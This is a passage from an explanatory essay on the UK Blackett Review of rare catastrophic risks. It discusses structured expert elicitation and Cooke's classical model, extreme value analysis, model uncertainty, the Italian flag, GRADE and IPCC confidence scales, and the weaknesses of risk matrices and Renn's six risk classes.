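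More research does not always solve the problem. The annex cites a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that new evidence can never lower the expected value of a decision, if we ignore the cost of gathering it. Good later conceded that evidence can look harmful to an onlooker who knows more than the investigator. The surveys of smokers were an example, because they made the public health scientists more confident of something false.

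### The Galeras eruption

The annex's main case is Galeras, a volcano in Colombia. In 1993 an unexpected explosion killed several scientists visiting the crater and a few tourists accompanying them. Beforehand, seismometers had recorded a few tornillos, a rare type of signal that volcanologists then understood poorly, but the other usual signs of an approaching eruption were absent.

Ten years later, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo, who both went on to join the Blackett panel, published an analysis of the episode with two colleagues in the *Journal of Volcanology and Geothermal Research*. They used Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by how much more probable each piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. They compared two imaginary people, a scientist mildly averse to epistemic risk and a safety-conscious person strongly averse to risk. The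 two gave different but plausible weights to the tornillos and to the missing signs.

A made-up example shows how two such people can reason correctly from the same seismograph record and still reach very different estimates. Both start by assuming a 1% chance of an explosion during the visit. The scientist thinks tornillos are 3 times as likely before an explosion as at other times, and that the absence of other signs is only 0.3 times as likely. The odds go from 1:99 to 0.9:99, so the chance is still about 1%. The cautious person uses factors of 20 and 0.8 and gets odds of 16:99, or a 14% chance.

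Aspinall and his colleagues' analysis suggests that some of the scientists may have judged, reasonably by their own values, that the data they could collect were worth the danger, accepting the risk that the hypothesis of no imminent eruption was wrong. The annex adds that the danger was clearly too high for the tourists to be there. The analysis was made ten years later, so it can't establish what anyone at the crater believed, and Aspinall and his colleagues chose the weights knowing that the volcano had exploded. It is best read as showing that experts can disagree widely without being careless.

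### Should government choose experts who are willing to be wrong?

The annex therefore proposes that if government wants probabilities for very rare events, it should ask the "right" type of expert, meaning people without an acute aversion to epistemic risk. The annex leaves open whether this rule is sound and how anyone would detect such an aversion.

Galeras is a poor argument for the rule, because the people who died there were, by the annex's account, willing to accept epistemic risk. Scientists who fear being wrong may also behave in opposite ways: those who fear raising a false alarm will wait, while those who fear missing a disaster will warn early. A government assessing catastrophes has good reason to avoid the first group but would be foolish to screen out the second, and a general test for aversion to error could exclude both.

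The rule might also select for overconfidence. A footnote in the same annex warns of experts who are so anxious to answer that they never suspend judgement, and who may give definite advice on weak evidence when under political pressure. An official choosing a panel would find it hard to tell these experts from the bold ones the annex recommends.

Overconfidence is common among experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave probability ranges for quantities whose true values the researchers knew or later learned. About three-quarters of the experts would fail a statistical test of accuracy at the 5% level. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) plotted where the true values fell in 6,761 of these forecasts and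 found them concentrated at the very low and very high ends of the experts' ranges, as happens when ranges are too narrow.

The failure rate may be somewhat inflated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the standard test assumes unrelated questions, whereas researchers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One unforeseen shock can then make an expert wrong on many questions. In 45 published studies, 75% of experts failed the test. If the questions carried only half as much information as the same number of unrelated questions, the share would be 53%. Even then, about half the experts would have failed, and a rule that favours boldness would probably make things worse, though no study has tested the rule directly.

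A better remedy is for government to ask experts how likely an event is, rather than whether it will happen. An expert who refuses to say whether a volcano will erupt may be willing to give a range for how often such volcanoes do, since the range can be as wide as their uncertainty requires. The annex also recommends this approach, which it calls structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for drawing probability judgements from several experts and combining them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the procedure it cites.

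### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method, known as the classical model, treats each expert's estimates as a hypothesis to test. An analyst asks each expert for three estimates of every quantity. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest estimate, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. Some of the quantities are ones the government wants to know. The others are seed questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn.

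Seed questions can be ordinary. In a study of foodborne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, described by Cooke and colleagues, analysts told 48 experts that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and asked how many contained salmonella. The answer was 200. In a British study, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator asked about past changes in food prices as seed questions and about future changes as the questions of interest. Researchers typically use about ten seed questions.

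The three estimates divide the possible values into four ranges. Over many questions, an accurate expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them. The calibration score measures how well the actual proportions match. With N seed questions, actual proportions s and expected proportions p, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

adding up over the four ranges. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Roughly speaking, it is the chance that a perfectly accurate expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

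Suppose Anna, Ben and Clare each answer ten seed questions. One true answer falls below Anna's lowest estimate, four fall in each of the middle ranges, and one falls above her highest. Her T is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889) = 0.89, and her score is 0.83. That is the best possible score with ten questions, because the number of answers in each range must be whole. Ben's ranges are much too narrow, and eight of the ten answers fall outside them. His T is 27.3 and his score is about 0.000005. Clare's ranges are so wide that they contain every answer, and she scores 0.55.

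Clare's result shows why the method needs another measure. With only ten questions, calibration hardly penalises an expert for being vague. The information score penalises vagueness by comparing the expert's estimates with an even spread over the whole plausible range. For each question, the score is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the fraction of the plausible range that each of the four intervals covers. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the plausible range is always 0 to 100 and each person gives the same three estimates for every question.

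| | Anna | Ben | Clare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates (5%, 50%, 95%) | 10, 50, 90 | 40, 50, 60 | 6, 50, 94 |
| True answers in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.000005 | 0.55 |
| Information score | 0.037 | 1.15 | 0.002 |
| Share of the weight | 96.5% | 0.02% | 3.5% |

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Ben is by far the most informative of the three, but this can't make up for his poor calibration, because calibration scores often differ by a factor of many thousands and information scores differ much less. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Many analysts also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight, and choose the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.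 This is called optimisation, and it often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

The analyst averages the experts' distributions rather than their estimates because averaging estimates can hide disagreement. If two experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and which both think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the distributions keeps both ranges as possibilities, so a lone dissenter's view is still visible in the result. A panel that has to reach consensus may hide the dissent.

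### Does weighting experts by performance work?

Researchers generally agree that structured group elicitation reduces bias, but they still disagree about how to combine the answers, according to Hanea, McBride and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The obvious alternative to Cooke's weights is to give every expert the same weight, which needs no seed questions.

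*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 32 of them. But the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier comparisons of the same type, and adds that judging the methods by Cooke's score may have favoured Cooke's method.

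A fair test would use the questions of real interest, but researchers rarely learn the answers to those. They therefore use some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue in 2008, left out one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage when they extended the exercise to 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they later extended it to 40.

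Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them, and his example is convincing. Two experts predict a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. They have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads appears four times as credible as the other, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the tail just removed. Each removal lowers the weight of whoever predicted the missing answer well. Later researchers therefore held back larger groups of questions.

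| Out-of-sample test | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen (2008), one question held back | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014), every possible split | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, about 20% held back | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, about 20% held back | 49 | 42 |

If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins in 33 studies would be about 0.001, and the chance of 42 or more in 49 would be less than one in a million. The last two rows are not independent, because the 49 studies are an extension of the 33. Cooke also took part in both analyses, but he has published the data for others to check.

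Performance weights beat equal weights mainly by giving narrower ranges. On the questions held back, Cooke and colleagues found an average calibration score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly accurate forecaster would average, so the loss of accuracy is small, and a narrower range is worth it in most applications. It is less attractive for rare catastrophes, because planners care most about the ends of the range, and a method that trims them could remove the outcomes planners need to see.

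There is better evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating artificial experts who could differ only by luck. If luck also explained the differences between the real experts, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Identifying the better experts is harder. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight on at least one subset of the seed questions, and seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it depending on the subset.

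Recent work has strengthened the general case for performance weighting and weakened the case for optimisation. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, applied five measures of accuracy to the 49 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights on four, and the researchers found that the fifth overlooks important biases. This largely answers the complaint that the method does better only on its own measure of accuracy. Calleo then simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested the combined forecasts on 40 new ones. The error from performance weights was between 81% and 87% of the error from equal weights without optimisation, but between 94% and 101% with it, so the usual practice of optimising lost most of the benefit. Real experts may differ from simulated ones,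 but the finding is consistent with the unstable weights in the ice sheet study.

More seed questions would make the weights steadier. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement (2026)* tests Cooke's weights on a panel of language models, where accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. Human experts seldom have the patience to answer fifty, and none of the 49 studies used more than 21.

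Government may get much of the benefit from asking experts for probability ranges, before any weighting by performance. The usual way to use a panel is to ask each member for a best guess and average the answers. Across the seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error of this approach was 1.46 times that of combining full probability ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times that of combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges.

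### Rare events and shared blind spots

Seed questions can test whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time, but they provide very little evidence about how well the expert estimates extremes. For example, an expert might name a flood level that should be exceeded once in 1,000 cases when the true figure is once in 100. If the expert makes the same error on ten seed questions, there is still a 90% chance that no answer exceeds the levels they name, compared with 99% for a perfectly calibrated expert. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of questions. A good score on everyday quantities is therefore only indirect evidence that an expert's estimate of a catastrophe can be trusted.

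Weighting experts also doesn't help when the whole panel makes the same mistake. For the 2018 ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke measured where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts less than 2%. An answer that surprised one expert usually surprised the others. The seismologists who underestimated the Japanese fault would have shared the same error, so reweighting them would have changed little. The remedy is to bring in people with different knowledge, which is why the review's advice on mixed panels matters even where elicitation is done well.

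The method also takes considerable work. Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on good seed questions often takes longer than writing them, and that the hardest part is finding analysts with enough mathematics. They add that officials who cannot explain the method to their superiors are unlikely to adopt it. The Cabinet Office could not sensibly use it every year for every risk in the NRA, but could use it for the few whose place on the matrix depends almost entirely on judgement. For the rest, it could at least ask outside experts for a range instead of a single score.

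## How can a risk be assessed when its probability is itself uncertain?

After experts give a probability range, officials must turn it into an assessment that ministers can act on. The review recommends that departments use probabilistic analysis where it is available (recommendation 5) and that the owners of NRA risks consider "supplementary approaches" to likelihood and impact (recommendation 10). Which of these helps depends on the evidence. Statisticians can extrapolate from the long records of floods and aircraft landings to rarer events. Many of the worst risks have no such record, so giving a single figure for their probability would overstate what is known.

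### Scores, scenarios and distributions

The Government Office for Science describes three ways of assessing a risk. In a heuristic assessment, experts or stakeholders give a subjective score, such as red, amber or green. The Office accepts this method where there is little to measure, but usually prefers numbers. A deterministic assessment calculates the loss from one specific scenario, often a defined worst case. For example, an assessor could set the maximum number of passenger deaths in a single-aircraft crash at the capacity of an Airbus A380, the largest airliner in service. The third method, the probabilistic analysis in recommendation 5, covers the whole range of possible losses.

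The A380 gives a firm limit because an aircraft has a fixed number of seats, but natural hazards seldom have such a limit. The panel member Gordon Woo points out in *Catastrophe risk engineering* that the "highest expected" wave, which engineers might design a tsunami barrier to withstand, is ambiguous because new events keep breaking historical records. After the tsunami of March 2011 overtopped Japan's defences, a government-appointed reassessment doubled, tripled and even quadrupled the design heights set in 2003 for the exposed south-eastern coast. The engineers who built the Fukushima nuclear plant forty years earlier had aimed for absolute safety against earthquakes. Woo thinks this approach was a mistake, because anyone who believes a plant is absolutely safe has no reason to ask how likely it is to fail.

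Worst cases for different hazards are also hard to compare because they differ in likelihood as well as impact. Suppose one department's worst flood would cost £10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, while another department's worst tornado would cost £2 billion and has a 1 in 50 chance. The flood would cost five times as much, but its average annual cost is £10 million, compared with £40 million for the tornado. If the first department had instead chosen a £2 billion flood with a 1 in 20 chance, the flood's average would have been £100 million, so the ranking depends on how extreme a scenario each department chooses. With a full distribution of losses for each hazard, officials can compare hazards on the same basis, such as the loss that each has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding in a year.

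Insurers use both methods. According to the review, they check probabilistic models against scenarios to avoid relying too much on complex mathematics. It gives the example of the disaster tests that Lloyd's sets for its syndicates. The compulsory scenarios in the current version, *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, include a UK flood, a cyber attack and two Atlantic windstorms in succession. Each syndicate must also devise two scenarios of its own, for large losses that the compulsory ones miss. Lloyd's guidance for 2026 generally limits a syndicate's loss before reinsurance in any scenario to 80% of its capital plus forecast profit, and its loss after reinsurance to 30%.

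These limits make a scenario useful even without a probability, because the syndicate has to survive the event however rare it is. Dougal Goodman suggested something similar for government at the Royal Society in November 2010. Government could decide the greatest damage it was able to manage, which the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary gives as "say a 5% drop in GDP". Such a test could show whether the country would cope with a disaster, but ministers would still need some idea of the disaster's probability to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

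### Estimating the tail from data

Extreme value analysis uses the largest events on record to estimate the chance of larger ones. One of the review's annexes recommends it where data exist. The analyst chooses a high threshold, such as a river level that floods pass about once a year, and studies only how far events go beyond it. As Belzile and Davison (2026) explain in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, these excesses approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, if the threshold is high enough. For an event Y that has passed the threshold u, the chance of its going more than x further is

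P(Y − u > x | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter σ sets the unit of distance above the threshold. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, so very large events are more common, and a negative ξ sets a maximum possible size.

| Shape parameter ξ | Chance of going 3 scale units past the threshold | Chance of going 10 scale units past it |
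|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.8% | 0 |
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 11.8% | 1.0% |

Raising ξ from 0 to 0.3 slightly more than doubles the chance of an event at least three units above the threshold, but it multiplies the chance of one at least ten units above by about 217. If the data contain only moderately large events, both values can fit quite well, and the analyst still won't know whether a disaster of the larger size is a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 20,000 event among those that pass the threshold.

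More data reduce the uncertainty in the shape parameter ξ only slowly. Pisarenko and Sornette's *Characterization of the Frequency of Extreme Events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* gives the standard error of ξ as (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. With an estimate of 0.3 from 75 events, the standard error is 0.15, and the 95% range for ξ runs from about 0 to 0.6. The chance of going ten units past the threshold could then be anything from 0.005% to 4%. A river that passes the threshold once a year would take 75 years to produce that many events, and the climate and the riverbanks may change in that time. Belzile and Davison suggest 20 events as a practical minimum, which would make the standard error almost twice as large.

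Lowering the threshold brings in more events, but the formula describes only the far tail, so ordinary events can distort the fit. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold. Analysts then usually treat their chosen threshold as if it were known to be right. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that this misstates the uncertainty of the final estimate, and proposes repeatedly resampling the data so that the estimate reflects uncertainty about the threshold.

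Some estimates are more reliable than this suggests. In summer rainfall records from Padua covering 1878 to 2016, Belzile and Davison found that the estimate of ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the estimated once-in-100-years rainfall stayed roughly constant. The record covers 139 years, so estimating a 100-year event requires little extrapolation. Problems grow with further extrapolation. Pisarenko and Sornette fitted the distribution to nearly 5,000 earthquakes in subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides under another, and found that the very largest departed from the curve. There were at most 15 to 20 of these, too few to show which other formula would fit better.

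The review gives the example of "deep landings" at Heathrow, in which an aircraft touches down far along the runway. An unpublished analysis of a major airline's flight records had found heavy tails in certain undesirable events, including deep landings. Pilots normally cope with a deep landing, but the review suggests that if an extreme one coincided with brake failure in very wet conditions, a jumbo jet could run off the end of the runway and on to the M25 motorway.

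The review gives no value for ξ and no probability, but an invented example shows how much ξ matters. Suppose that one landing in 100,000 passes the threshold and that an aircraft overruns if it goes ten scale units further. Heathrow had about 230,000 landings a year, so 2.3 of them would pass the threshold. An overrun would happen about once in 9,600 years if ξ were 0, and about once in 44 years if ξ were 0.3. An airport might accept the first risk but would have to act on the second. The combination with brake failure and rain is even harder to assess. Multiplying the three small probabilities is correct only if the events are independent, and bad weather might well make a deep landing more likely.

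Heathrow is also a favourable case because landings there are frequent and airlines measure them. Nobody has 20 comparable records of a severe solar storm hitting a modern power grid, so the qualification in recommendation 5, "where it is available", excludes many of the risks that most concerned the panel.

### When the model may be wrong

A calculated probability can also mislead because the model behind it omits something. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives the example of nuclear reactors. For years, regulators estimated from models that the average reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After the meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, the actual rate was higher than one per 4,000 years of reactor operation. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as a single accident, because they had one cause, would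 halve the rate but leave it more than 100 times the estimate. This suggests that the modellers had left out some of the ways reactors fail, although the record mixes old and new designs and so does not refute the estimate for any particular reactor.

A small chance that a model is wrong can contribute more to the overall risk than the probability the model calculates. Suppose a model gives an accident a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year, but its users see a 1% chance that it has missed something that would make the true figure 1 in 4,000. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.00025, or about 1 in 290,000. More than two-thirds of that comes from the 1% doubt, so refining the model's own calculation would achieve little. *Out of sight but still in mind* concludes that assessors should not dismiss a highly consequential event solely because its probability is low if they know very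 little about it.

The panel member David Spiegelhalter worked on this problem while the review was under way. Spiegelhalter and Riesch (2011), in *Don't know, can't know*, distinguish five levels of uncertainty. In the case of a river flood, they might be:

1. Event uncertainty: whether a flood happens this year, even if its probability is known.
2. Parameter uncertainty: what the value of ξ is.
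3. Model uncertainty: whether the generalised Pareto formula fits this river.
4. Acknowledged inadequacies: what the analyst knows the model omits, such as new building upstream.
5. Unknown inadequacies: what nobody has thought of.

Analysts can express event, parameter and model uncertainty as probabilities, but not the faults that lie outside all their models. Spiegelhalter and Riesch conclude that advisers should openly acknowledge to policymakers that their advice depends on assumptions. In his slides for a 2013 symposium, *Handling uncertainty*, Spiegelhalter suggested different forms of answer for different states of knowledge. Analysts can give a probability distribution if they are confident, or list scenarios if they are more cautious. If they doubt their models, they should say what is missing, and if they are completely ignorant, they should "be ready for surprises".

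### The Italian flag

The review describes several ways to show that a probability is uncertain. The simplest is the Italian flag, which the panel member Patrick Godfrey helped to develop. The assessor takes a proposition, such as "this system will work", and divides a bar from 0 to 1 into green for the evidence in favour, red for the evidence against and white for what is unknown. If green takes up g of the bar and red takes up r, the probability lies between g and 1 − r. For the proposition that a fair coin will land heads, the bar is half green and half red, with a thin strip of white if we allow for losing the coin.

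Suppose engineers ask whether a flood barrier will close in a storm surge. Tests and inspections justify 0.70 of green, and some corrosion justifies 0.05 of red. Nobody has studied whether the barrier's power supply would survive the storm, so the other 0.25 is white, and the chance of failure is between 5% and 30%. Assume that a surge is certain to come during the barrier's life, that a failure would then do £1 billion of damage, and that a second barrier costing £100 million would prevent it. The second barrier is worth building if the chance of failure is above 10%, but the flag does not show whether the chance is above or below that figure.

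It does show what to investigate. If a study of the power supply turned 0.20 of the white green, the chance of failure would be at most 10% and the second barrier would not be worth its cost. If the same amount turned red, the chance of failure would be at least 25% and the case for building the second barrier would be strong. The white part also grows as systems become more complex. If a town is safe only when two such barriers both close, and they fail independently, multiplying the bounds gives 0.49 and 0.90, so the white part grows from 0.25 to 0.41.

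When research cannot reduce the white part in time, the Government Office for Science recommends strategies that do not depend on the missing knowledge. At Fukushima, nobody could be sure how high a tsunami might be. Cooling that continued without power, for example by convection to the sea, would have made the plant much less vulnerable whatever the tsunami's height.

The flag's weakness is that its proportions are judgements, so two engineers could read the same inspection report and draw different flags. It also gives no rule for what to do if the break-even point falls in the white. Given the same flag, a cautious minister would plan for the 30% chance of failure, while a thrifty one might take the middle of the range.

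### GRADE and the IPCC

A different solution, used in medicine, is to give an estimate and rate the evidence for it separately. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that reviews research on treatments, does this with a scale called GRADE. The version in the Blackett Review has four ratings.

| Quality of evidence | What further research would do |
|---|---|
| High | Very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate |
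| Moderate | Likely to affect confidence considerably, and may change the estimate |
| Low | Very likely to affect confidence considerably, and likely to change the estimate |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain |

The review reproduces part of a Cochrane table on treatment after surgery for cervical cancer. The review's text describes the treatment as chemotherapy, but the table's column heading is radiotherapy. Without the treatment, 160 patients in 1,000 die within five years. With it, an estimated 134 do, with a 95% range of 48 to 378, so the treatment might prevent 112 deaths per 1,000 patients or cause another 218. The estimate is based on two studies with 397 participants, and the Cochrane reviewers rated the evidence as moderate. A patient can learn from the table that the best guess is a modest benefit, that harm is quite possible, and that new trials could change the estimate.

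The rating adds information that the range lacks. Understanding Uncertainty's *Handling uncertainty about climate change*, from the Cambridge programme on public understanding of risk, points out that a large but poorly conducted analysis can produce a narrow range and still be unconvincing. It also recommends that UK risk registers acknowledge uncertainty. The lowest likelihood rating in local registers was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, and it doubts that people could estimate such figures without uncertainty.

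The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, is more reluctant to give numbers. In the guidance for its fifth report, it asks authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They can then express confidence in a finding on a five-point scale from very low to very high. They add a probability only when appropriate, and may give only an order of magnitude. According to the Government Office for Science, the guidance means that authors should give a probability distribution for a quantity only if they have high confidence in the conclusion.

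The IPCC's 2007 report used "high confidence" to mean about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, but applied the phrase to some poorly supported statements, such as that farm yields in Africa might fall by up to 50% by 2020. The website Understanding Uncertainty called this statement "fairly vacuous", since a fall of any size up to half would be consistent with it. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures, wanted it to abandon the numerical confidence scale. The website agreed, but suggested that the IPCC might do better to learn from GRADE than to rely on its own scale of evidence and agreement. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, reports that the IPCC still used two scales for its wording, one of them the qualitative confidence scale.

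The Blackett review advises against exaggerating the difference between GRADE and the IPCC guidance, because both leave room for caution. The difference may be small in climate science, where many findings rest on strong evidence, but the evidence on rare catastrophes is nearly always weak, so the IPCC's rule would often leave the most serious risks without a number. Officials would still have to place those risks on the NRA's likelihood scale, and would probably choose a number themselves, with less expertise and no caveat.

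Withholding a number can also deprive a minister of useful information. Suppose a £10 million precaution would prevent a £50 billion loss. It is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A minister told only that confidence is low cannot tell whether the chance is above or below that threshold. If experts put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the precaution is probably worth buying even though the evidence is poor, because the true chance would have to be less than a fifth of their lowest estimate to change the answer. A range from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000 would leave the decision open, but the minister would know that research could settle it.

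GRADE has the opposite drawback, since people can easily copy a number without its rating. Figures can also make a guess seem more authoritative than it is. Spiegelhalter's slides quote President Obama's complaint about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" in the intelligence on Osama bin Laden's hiding place. The deputy director of the CIA had told Obama that he would not put the probability above 60% even with a human source confirming the location.

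Researchers still disagree about whether to assign probabilities under deep uncertainty. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* argues that doing so can hide ignorance. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which uses structured elicitation to study ice sheets and sea level, argues instead that poor data and untested models have always been normal in risk analysis. It treats an expert's probability as a measure of the expert's own uncertainty, so there is no unknown "true" distribution that the expert must know before giving one.

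That reply is a good reason to ask for the number, but not for the number alone. If a minister must make a single decision tonight, a well-supported 10% and a rough 10% justify the same action. The quality of the evidence matters when the minister can wait, pay for research or choose a plan that is easy to change later. Most planning for rare events allows such choices, which favours GRADE's combination of an estimate and a rating of the evidence. In Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, James Painter of the Reuters Institute said of the IPCC's two scales that probabilities are easier to understand than confidence levels, "but you do need both".

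### What a risk matrix hides

The NRA's matrix gave each risk a single position without rating the evidence for it. Woo defended matrices as a compact way to compare very different dangers and to force engineers to admit that no design is perfectly safe. Cox, the best-known critic of matrices, showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can put very different risks in one cell or rank the smaller of two risks higher. Its categories are also too crude to show where money would do most good, and different users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

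Cox proved that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe events are rarer than mild ones, which is roughly the pattern in a national register. Eight to Late (2009), a blog, discusses his proof. Suppose, for example, that probability and impact are each measured from 0 to 1, and that the size of a risk is their product. A simple matrix rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if just one is above. Suppose also that the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with an impact of 0.4 and a probability of 0.35 has a size of 0.14 and rates as low. A risk with an impact of 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 has a size of 0.035 and rates as medium. Under these assumptions, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so the matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

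This pattern is artificially neat, and the UK's logarithmic scales avoid its worst effects because a step along either axis multiplies the risk. But they still lose a lot of information. The lowest likelihood band in the 2017 public register covered anything below 1 in 500, according to *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021). A 1 in 600 risk and a 1 in 1,000,000 risk would therefore look equally likely. The matrix also hides uncertainty, since an expert range of 0.3% to 20% would cover three of the five bands but appear as one point.

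Readers may also misjudge the scales. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments on hypothetical flood risks, with 2,699 people in total, and found that matrices did not always convey the information better than a short text. People understood the matrices better when the labels rose at the same rate as the values (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when the labels ran from 1 to 5, as in the 2017 register.

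Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, criticised the process around the matrix as well. His detailed evidence concerned the Dutch assessment, which mixed different methods of estimating likelihood, combined impacts rigidly, forced comparisons between very different scenarios and had no clear rule for deciding which risks were acceptable. He thought such faults were not unique to the Netherlands. He recommended external review and warned that an assessment run by experts might pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians.

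### Renn's six classes

The review's main alternative to the matrix comes from Ortwin Renn, who built on work by the German Advisory Council on Global Change. Renn's nine criteria are extent of damage, probability, incertitude (how uncertain the estimates are), ubiquity (how widely the harm spreads), persistency (how long it lasts), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it), delay effect (how long it takes to appear), violation of equity (whether some people bear the harm while others benefit) and potential of mobilisation (how much public conflict it could cause). Radioactive contamination and a conventional explosion might do similar immediate damage, for example, but contamination lasts longer and is harder to clean up.

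Renn reduced the criteria to six classes with names from Greek mythology, each linked to a type of strategy.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Examples | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants | Science-based |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Floods, earthquakes | Science-based |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Interventions in ecosystems, the greenhouse effect | Precautionary |
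| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain and persistent | Organic pollutants, hormone-disrupting chemicals | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | High | High but delayed | Climate change caused by humans | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low | Low but widely feared | Mobile phones, electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

A science-based strategy means working out the probability, reducing the potential for disaster and building resilience. Under a precautionary strategy, government contains the hazard and looks for substitutes before the science is complete. A discursive strategy uses public participation and communication to raise concern about a Cassandra risk, which people neglect, or to build trust over a Medusa risk, which they fear.

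The boundaries between classes are less clear than the table suggests. Climate change appears in two classes, once as the greenhouse effect and once under its own name, and the two classes require different strategies. A risk's class can also depend on how much assessors have studied it. Before 2010, Icelandic ash would have been a Pythia risk, because nobody had worked out either its likelihood or how much disruption it could cause. Research into both might have made it a Cyclops or Damocles risk.

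Beddington presented Renn's scheme in November 2010 but later decided against it. In 2020 he told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that the review's "alternative schema" was "very complicated" and that it was very hard to see how government could usefully adopt it. He did not name Renn, but Renn's is the only scheme in the review that would replace the matrix. Beddington preferred the matrix partly because the public could understand it.

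His objection is strong if departments would have had to score dozens of risks on nine criteria every year. They already struggled to judge two, and the review offers no evidence that Renn's classes lead to better decisions. But recommendation 10 asked for supplements to the existing method, so officials could have kept the matrix and added Renn's class as a label. This would at least have shown ministers whether a risk needed research, precaution or public debate. A bar for the range of likelihood and a GRADE-style rating of the evidence would have been simpler still, and would have distinguished a well-studied 1 in 1,000 risk from a guess. Denmark has tried something similar by rating the strength of knowledge behind its National Risk Profile. However, Taarup (2025) argues in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* that there has been too little debate about how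 well such ratings work in a report that covers so many risks.

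## How did the review say government should prepare and spend?

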